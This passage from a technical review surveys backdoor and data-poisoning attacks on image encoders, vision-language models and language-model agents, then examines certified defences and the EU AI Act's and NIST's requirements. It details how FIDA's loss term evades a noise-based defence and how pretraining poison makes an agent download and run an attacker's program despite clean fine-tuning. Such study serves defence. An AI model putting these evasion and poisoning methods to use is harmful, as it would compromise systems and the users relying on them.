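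With the eyebrow trigger, the attack succeeded 97% to 99.9% of the time in classifying race, emotion and age. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy on clean inputs as negligible, but it reached six percentage points on emotion with one of the two pretraining datasets. The success rate also varied with the supplier's choice of pretraining method and trigger. On race classification, it fell from 99.8% with SimCLR to 88% with BYOL and 80% with MoCo v2, and it was 82% with a beard as the trigger. BadEncoder succeeded 93% of the time in the same setting.

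FIDA's main novelty is a loss term that helps it evade defences. Some defences add noise to an image and flag it as suspicious if its embedding hardly moves, since a strong trigger tends to hold the embedding in place. FIDA trains the encoder to move the embeddings of triggered images when noise is present. One such defence, SymND, cut the success rate on race from 99.7% to 1.2% when this term was left out, but had no effect when it was included.

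The backdoor also worked without a classifier. The researchers used the frozen encoder to search a collection of faces for the closest matches to a photograph. With the trigger, the best match came from the attacker's chosen group 56% of the time, compared with 12% for a clean encoder. For the top five matches, the figures were 94% and 49%, so reporting only the 94% would overstate the attack's effect.

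Strong blur and JPEG compression weakened the attack considerably, so a trigger that works on a digital file may fail after a camera or website has processed it. Distillation on clean images reduced the attack's success rate to about 3% for emotion, but the rate for race was still 45% to 46%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the backdoor survived.

However, another of their experiments suggests that distillation may have removed the backdoor from both tasks. When they removed the loss term that connects the trigger with the target class, the measured rate on race was still 45.3%. The target class was "White", and the standard measure seems to count photographs of white people that the classifier labels correctly, so an encoder without a working backdoor may also get a rate of about 45%. After distillation, accuracy on clean images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than with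 the original encoder.

### Inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, a language model that writes the answer, and a small connector that translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an attacker could put a backdoor in one of these parts and republish it through an open repository. Its attack puts the backdoor in the connector, so the system can be compromised even if the encoder is clean.

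Liu and Zhang's attack on the encoder, BadVision, is meant to make the system describe any image with the trigger as if it were one particular target image, such as a cat lying on a carpet. This is harder than making a classifier choose the wrong class, because the attacker also wants to control details such as colour and background. The encoder output involved is also larger. A classifier may use an embedding of 512 numbers, whereas the language model receives a more detailed output that can exceed 40,000.

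The attacker first searches for a faint pattern that moves images towards the target in the clean encoder, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They then retrain the encoder on 5,000 images with BadEncoder's two aims and a third, which is for the encoder to react normally to other faint patterns. The weights need to change less because the pattern already moves images part of the way towards the target.

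Liu and Zhang asked the complete systems to describe 10,000 images from five datasets and counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main subject of the target image:

| Attack | LLaVA with CLIP | MiniGPT-4 with EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, clean encoder | 10% to 53% | 0% to 3% |
| BadEncoder | 0% to 4% | 99% to 100% |
| BadVision | 100% | 98% to 99% |

When a photograph of a small office contained the trigger, MiniGPT-4 described a cat lying on a rug with a toy in its paw, rather than just inserting a fixed phrase. It could also continue a conversation about the cat, which may make the error more convincing to a user.

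LLaVA's scores on ordinary images fell by an average of 1.4 points over eight tests. On images with the trigger, its average relative error was 77.6%. It still answered nearly 35% of questions about these images correctly on two of the tests, but many of those correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, where its 54% accuracy was close to guessing. It answered about 15% of open-ended questions correctly.

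BadEncoder failed in LLaVA, damaging the encoder so badly that the system performed poorly even without the trigger. Liu and Zhang suggest that this version of CLIP lacked the capacity to learn the backdoor while keeping its normal behaviour. An attack that works well on small classifiers can therefore fail in a larger system, and the result depends on the encoder. EVA learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and its results show that a supplier can also plant a backdoor in this kind of encoder. Evidence from data poisoning is scarce for such encoders.

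The same poisoned encoder worked without further backdoor training in a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Attacks on the connector and language model had to be repeated for each size. One of them, ImgTroj, succeeded 86% of the time on the smaller model and 66% on the larger one. The encoder is therefore the more efficient target for an attacker who wants to reach many products.

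Liu and Zhang also tested whether poisoned data could achieve this. They implanted two existing attacks, one by Carlini and Terzis and the other Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, in two smaller CLIP encoders, then measured how similar triggered images were to the target image. The largest increase was from 0.232 to 0.265. They conclude that such poisoning is ineffective for their purpose, but matching one particular image is an unusually strict goal. A false caption connects a trigger with a description such as "banana", not with the details of one photograph. A vision-language model might still mention a banana when given an image with the trigger, and these measurements can't rule that out.

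Their results also don't cover a developer who trains the encoder along with the rest of the system, since both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 keep the encoder frozen.

### Through the later training of a language model

Language models provide a better test of whether the damage survives retraining, because developers normally change all of a model's weights after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two answers, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO). If the poison was only in the pretraining data, this later training could overwrite its effects.

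The damage sometimes survives fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and others (a different group from the one behind CorruptEncoder) in which poisoning a small fraction of the pretraining data caused harmful behaviour that survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. That study examined chatbots' text output. Its poison imitated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant gives the response the attacker wants.

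In their own study, from October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poison could also lead to actions by an agent, a model whose output a computer executes as commands. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose answers a program could check.

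The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could later replace that program without changing the model. The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could occur in an ordinary request without the attacker doing anything.

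They also compared two kinds of poison. One followed the earlier study and imitated conversations. The other stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary-looking documents. The table shows how often the agent produced the command after all the training, with 0.1% poison:

| Model size | Poison | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Stated as a fact | 13.1% | 2.1% |
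| 1.7 billion | Stated as a fact | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | Stated as a fact | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| 4 billion | Imitated conversations | 3.2% | 0.0% |

These figures need careful reading, because Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if at least one contained the command. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of producing it, the reported rate would be

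$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

A reported rate of 92.7% would then require only about an 8% chance of success per attempt, and a rate of 10.5% would require about 0.35%. This chance probably differs between requests, so the average could be higher. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by noting that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

Without the trigger, poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained on clean data never produced it, with or without the trigger. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on these tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

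### What weakened the effect

The later training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The rate was low for both triggers before supervised fine-tuning, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that becomes effective after clean fine-tuning.

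Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent how to respond without correcting the false fact it learned in pretraining. This would explain why poisoned text that stated the connection worked better than text that imitated conversations, since later examples could overwrite the conversational pattern. It also fits the point about image encoders, that training without the trigger does not directly change a model's response to the trigger.

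The amount of poison mattered much more than the stage of training. In a separate series with the largest model and the rare string, the final success rate fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, it was 1.4%. The researchers trained only one model at each rate and attribute the slight rise to chance. The paper's abstract mentions the 0.0005% rate in the same sentence as the success rate of about 92%, but the 92% result came from the file-path trigger, which this series didn't include.

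Even a poisoning rate of 0.0005% meant 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models write gibberish. The two studies measure success differently, but the comparison suggests that a backdoor that must survive later training and produce an exact command needs more poisoned documents than a simpler one.

Larger models were more vulnerable, and the amount of data can't explain the difference here, because all three sizes trained on the same number of poisoned tokens. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters. Many developers train on selected high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the effect of this stage on the poison is unknown. The attack used one fixed command, so it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could teach an agent to adapt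 its actions to the computer it is running on, or to insert subtle flaws into code.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, for example by isolating the agent from the rest of the computer or asking a person to approve risky commands. These checks don't require anyone to find the trigger, and they would work even when the trigger is an ordinary file path that a filter can't remove without disrupting normal use.

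## What can be proved about a pretrained encoder, and what do safety rules ask for?

Most defences have been tested only against particular attacks, so a new attack could still defeat them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction, whatever the poisoned examples look like. Researchers have such proofs for classifiers trained on labelled data. The Platonic Representation Defense offers a guarantee for encoders, but only against random mismatches between images.

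### Putting the prediction to a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the best-known certified defence against poisoning. The defence divides the training data into k parts and trains a separate classifier on each. It then assigns a new image the class that the most classifiers predict.

A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each example to a part based on that example alone, so adding one example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. For images, Levine and Feizi based the assignment on the sum of the pixel values.

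Suppose there are 200 classifiers, of which 140 vote "dog" and 60 vote "cat", a lead of 80 votes. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from "dog" to "cat" and reduces the lead by two. After 39 poisoned examples, "dog" still wins by 101 to 99. After 40, the vote is tied. The program breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first in its list, so the prediction withstands 40 poisoned examples if "dog" comes first and 39 if "cat" does. With two classes, the number is

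$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the winning class and n₂ is the number for the other class. The correction t is 0 if the winning class comes first in the list and 1 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the program does this calculation for each of the other classes and takes the smallest result.

In the proof, each example added or removed counts as one change. Altering an existing example counts as two, because the original is removed from one part of the training data and the altered version may be added to another. The lead of 80 votes therefore protects against about 40 additions but only about 20 alterations.

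Since the lead can't exceed k, no prediction can withstand more than k/2 poisoned examples. More parts raise this ceiling, but they also leave each classifier with less data. Levine and Feizi got these results on CIFAR-10:

| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images that half the test set withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
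| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The last column gives the largest attack for which at least half of the test images are both classified correctly and certified. With 1,000 parts, fewer than half of the test images are classified correctly even without an attack. Nine images is also small compared with the 500 that most backdoor studies added to CIFAR-10. The method did much better on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, where half of the test images were certified against 509 poisoned examples. Twenty digits per part were enough for each classifier to learn something useful.

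The guarantee extends to backdoors. If an image carries a trigger, its certificate means that the vote would have been the same without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on a clean model. BLTO's trigger fails this condition because it also fooled encoders trained without poison.

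### How many parts the data allows

Training many classifiers doesn't have to take longer than training one, because each sees only its own part of the data. Wang and Feizi tested this on ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 64 pixels, and made the networks narrower as the number of parts grew. Training took 2.9 hours in total with 16 parts, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large network. Classifying the 50,000 test images took longer, up to 119 seconds instead of 15.

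However, splitting a dataset of 1.28 million images into 16 parts protects against at most eight poisoned images. The number of parts is limited mainly by how much data each classifier needs. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest workable number by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples needed to learn the task.

A better way of combining classifiers might help, but perhaps not by much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by using each example to train several classifiers, according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the classifiers need as few examples as possible to learn. If this unproven conjecture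 is right, substantially better guarantees must come from classifiers that need less data, which are usually built on a pretrained encoder.

### Guarantees that start from a clean encoder

Levine and Feizi used an encoder in a second version of their defence, designed for an adversary who can change labels but not images. They trained SimCLR on all the images without labels, then trained a separate linear classifier on each part's labels. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half of the test images it withstood 392 changed labels.

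This version assumes that the unlabelled images are clean. All 1,000 classifiers share one encoder, so a poisoned image in the encoder's training data could in principle change every vote. The proof therefore gives no guarantee against an adversary who can add even one image to the pretraining data.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, measured how much a public CLIP encoder strengthens such guarantees. They used bagging, a similar method in which each classifier trains on a random sample of the labelled data. On STL10, with 5,000 labelled images, the results were:

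| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Average number of poisoned examples withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the pixels | 35.2% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 55.9% | 2.8 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 97.9% | 68.8 |

The averages cover only the test images that each method classified correctly. CLIP helps because a linear probe on good embeddings stays accurate even when it trains on a small sample, so the classifiers agree more often. Liu and colleagues assume that no adversary interfered with the encoder's pretraining, and they treat the encoder's own security as out of scope.

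*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) makes the same assumption. It is a method for few-shot classification, in which a user has an encoder and only a few labelled images per class. FCert measures the distance from a new image's embedding to each labelled image's embedding. For each class, it discards the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. It then assigns the image to the class with the smallest average.

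Suppose the user has five labelled dogs and five labelled cats, and FCert discards one distance at each end:

| Class | Distances | Average after discarding | Worst case with one poisoned image in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cat | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

To raise the dog's average distance as much as possible, an adversary replaces the nearest dog image with one very far away. FCert then discards that image and the one at distance 0.3, which leaves an average of 0.5. Replacing the farthest cat image with one very close lowers the cat's average to 0.8. "Dog" still wins, so no choice of one poisoned image per class can change the answer. With five images per class, FCert can discard at most the two smallest and two largest distances, so it can't certify against more than two poisoned images in a class.

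Now suppose the encoder has a backdoor that makes it embed a street picture containing a trigger as if it were a picture of a banana. The embedding is close to those of all the labelled bananas, even though those labelled images are clean. FCert then wrongly classifies the picture as a banana, and may correctly certify that poisoning two of the labelled images couldn't change this classification.

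Wang and colleagues say they rely on an encoder from a trusted party and leave compromised encoders to future work. They note that targeted poisoning affects only a few inputs and that the untargeted attack by Hao He and colleagues requires control of the whole pretraining set. Neither point applies to backdoors planted with a few hundred poisoned examples, because these affect every input that contains the trigger.

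### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved these guarantees without removing the assumption. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends FCert to use CLIP's text embeddings of the class names as well as the labelled images. On a subset of ImageNet with five classes and ten labelled images in each, the extended method correctly classified 92% of test images and certified them against three poisoned images, compared with 70% for FCert. The tests used only 50 images, but the difference is large. The text embeddings help because the adversary is assumed to have no influence over them, but an adversary who attacks CLIP's pretraining changes the link between images and text.

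In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certified which software tool a language-model agent chooses to call. They divided 50,000 examples of tool calls into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of the same pretrained one-billion-parameter model on each, and had the copies vote on the tool. For the median test case, an adversary would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool, almost the maximum that 500 votes allow. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Running all the models in turn on one GPU raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds.

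A median so close to the maximum means the 500 models were almost unanimous in at least half the cases. Part of this agreement probably comes from their shared starting point. If that starting point had a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, the models could agree just as closely on the attacker's answer, and the certificate would look equally strong.

Voting can also help against attacks too large for its guarantees to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences, far more than an ensemble of 20 models can be certified against. In the setting where the attack worked best, it succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the ensemble. Their attack wasn't designed for an ensemble, so an adaptive one might succeed more often.

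The voting proofs make the pessimistic assumption that one poisoned example always gives the adversary control of the vote cast by the classifier trained on its part of the data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses knowledge of each classifier to work out what the adversary can achieve, and the gains are large when there are few parts. Pretraining would need this kind of improvement, because every extra part means training another encoder. But the certificate covers only changes to labels, and contrastive pretraining doesn't use labels. Its exact version for neural networks also applies to infinitely wide ones. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies training without a vote, but its test on a pretrained model, which used medical images, introduced the poison only during fine-tuning.

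| Work | What the adversary may poison | What the guarantee takes as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, version with SimCLR | Labels | All training images |
| Liu, Qu and colleagues | Labelled data for the later task | The CLIP encoder |
| FCert | The few labelled images | The encoder |
| Lai and colleagues | The few labelled images | CLIP's image and text encoders |
| Ghitu and Wicker | Fine-tuning and preference data | The pretrained language model |
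| *Abstract Gradient Training*, medical test | Images added during fine-tuning | The pretrained model |

No certificate from 2025 or 2026 has turned up that covers poisoned pretraining data for a contrastive encoder.

### What it would take to certify pretraining

The obvious approach is to divide the pretraining data and train one encoder on each part, but embeddings from separate encoders can't simply be put to a vote. The contrastive loss depends only on how similar embeddings are to each other, so rotating or reflecting them all together leaves it unchanged. One encoder might map dogs to (1, 0) and cats to (0, 1), while an equally good one does the reverse. Averaging the two maps both animals to (0.5, 0.5), which makes them indistinguishable. Choosing the most common embedding doesn't work either, because two encoders almost never produce exactly the same one.

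Votes for classes can be counted, but nobody knows the classes until a user has a task. The user could then train a linear probe on each encoder, or use zero-shot classification if the encoders are CLIP models, and let the classifiers vote. The developer would have to hand over all the encoders, and the user would have to run every image through each of them. The guarantee would apply only to that user's classifier, not to the encoders. The labelled data would also have to be clean or divided into parts.

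The second difficulty is the number of encoders needed. To withstand the 300 poisoned pairs of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor in the worst case, a prediction needs a lead of 601 votes if ties go to the wrong class. That takes at least 601 separately pretrained encoders even if they all agree, and about 1,500 if 70% vote for the right class and 30% for its closest rival.

Dividing well-known datasets among 601 encoders would leave each with the following:

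| Dataset | Pairs in total | Pairs per encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3 million | about 5,000 |
| CLIP's training set | 400 million | about 666,000 |
| LAION | 5.85 billion | about 9.7 million |

A CLIP model trained on all 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions reached only about 19% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, so encoders trained on 666,000 pairs would probably be very poor. A vote can be more accurate than the individual encoders, as it was on CIFAR-10, but weak encoders also disagree more, which shrinks the winning label's lead. With LAION, each encoder would have about three times as much data as Conceptual Captions contains, but only a fortieth of what the original CLIP had.

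A guarantee against smaller attacks is more realistic. Seven encoders that all agree can withstand the three poisoned pairs in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, because four votes would remain for the right answer. Dividing CLIP's training set among seven encoders would give each one 57 million pairs. An adversary could respond by adding a fourth poisoned pair, but a developer would at least know what the guarantee covers.

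Another reason the proof requires 601 encoders is its pessimistic assumption that a single poisoned pair can take over an encoder, whereas backdoors on CLIP have so far needed dozens. If someone proved that no backdoor could succeed with fewer than 75 poisoned pairs in an encoder's training data, nine unanimous encoders would be enough to withstand 300, since the adversary could take over only four of them. But 75 is only a number that one attack succeeded with, and the true minimum could be much lower, especially for encoders trained on less data. A proven minimum for realistic contrastive training would reduce the number of encoders needed for certification more than any improvement in the voting.

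### What the EU AI Act and NIST say

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Its fifth paragraph requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training dataset (which the Act calls "data poisoning") or the pretrained components used in training ("model poisoning").

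A company that builds on a downloaded encoder receives any poison from the encoder's web data as part of a pretrained component. The company is responsible for dealing with the poison but usually can't examine the data. Article 15 doesn't specify how many poisoned examples a system must withstand, name a test or require a proof. The words "where appropriate" also leave room for judgement about which measures a system needs.

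These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The original Act placed medical devices in the second group.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which is guidance rather than law. It describes targeted poisoning as notoriously difficult to defend against and recommends recording where data comes from and checking that nobody has altered it. Publishers of web-scale datasets can release cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if a file changes. A developer who checks downloaded images against these hashes will notice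 if an image has been replaced since the hashes were published, but not if it was already poisoned by then.

NIST's taxonomy also covers filtering, voting among several models, trigger reconstruction and inspection of finished models. It cautions that researchers designed most backdoor defences for convolutional image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. The caution also applies to encoders, since several of these defences failed on contrastive encoders even when the network was convolutional and the trigger was fixed.

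### A retinal scan classifier

Published tests are far from meeting these demands, as an example from medical imaging shows. *Abstract Gradient Training* used OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans with one normal and three abnormal classes. It first trained a model on three of the classes, leaving out the rarest, drusen (deposits under the retina). It then added drusen scans during fine-tuning and assumed that an adversary had poisoned some of them. This is realistic, because a hospital may have to collect examples of a rare condition from outside sources.

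The method calculates the model's guaranteed minimum accuracy under attacks on up to 10% of the data in each batch. This minimum fell as the attack grew. For backdoors, the adversary could also change the scan being classified. Even without any poison, a change of 0.009 to each pixel was enough to push the guaranteed accuracy below 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two of 255 brightness levels.

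For Article 15, such a test would help show how well a system withstands a manipulated training set. It gives no evidence about a manipulated pretrained component, because the researchers trained the starting model themselves on clean data. They also used a training method that makes the model resistant to small changes in its inputs, and most downloaded encoders don't have this resistance.

A company that uses a downloaded encoder for retinal scans would therefore have to rely on defences without a proof, which their developers tested mostly on everyday photographs. These defences may work differently on scans. Images from one scanner often share the same markings and background, so a filter that removes unusually dense groups could discard many clean scans. The tests of the Platonic Representation Defense don't show whether DINOv2 and SigLIP2 represent retinas similarly enough to distinguish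 drusen from a healthy eye, and the defence's guarantee doesn't cover confusion between such similar images.

The company could test the encoder by planting backdoors in copies of it, using triggers that could occur in a clinic, such as a scanner's label or a measurement mark, and checking whether its defences detect them. This would give a regulator some evidence about the company's measures. It couldn't show that the original encoder is clean, because a real attacker may have chosen a trigger that the company didn't try.
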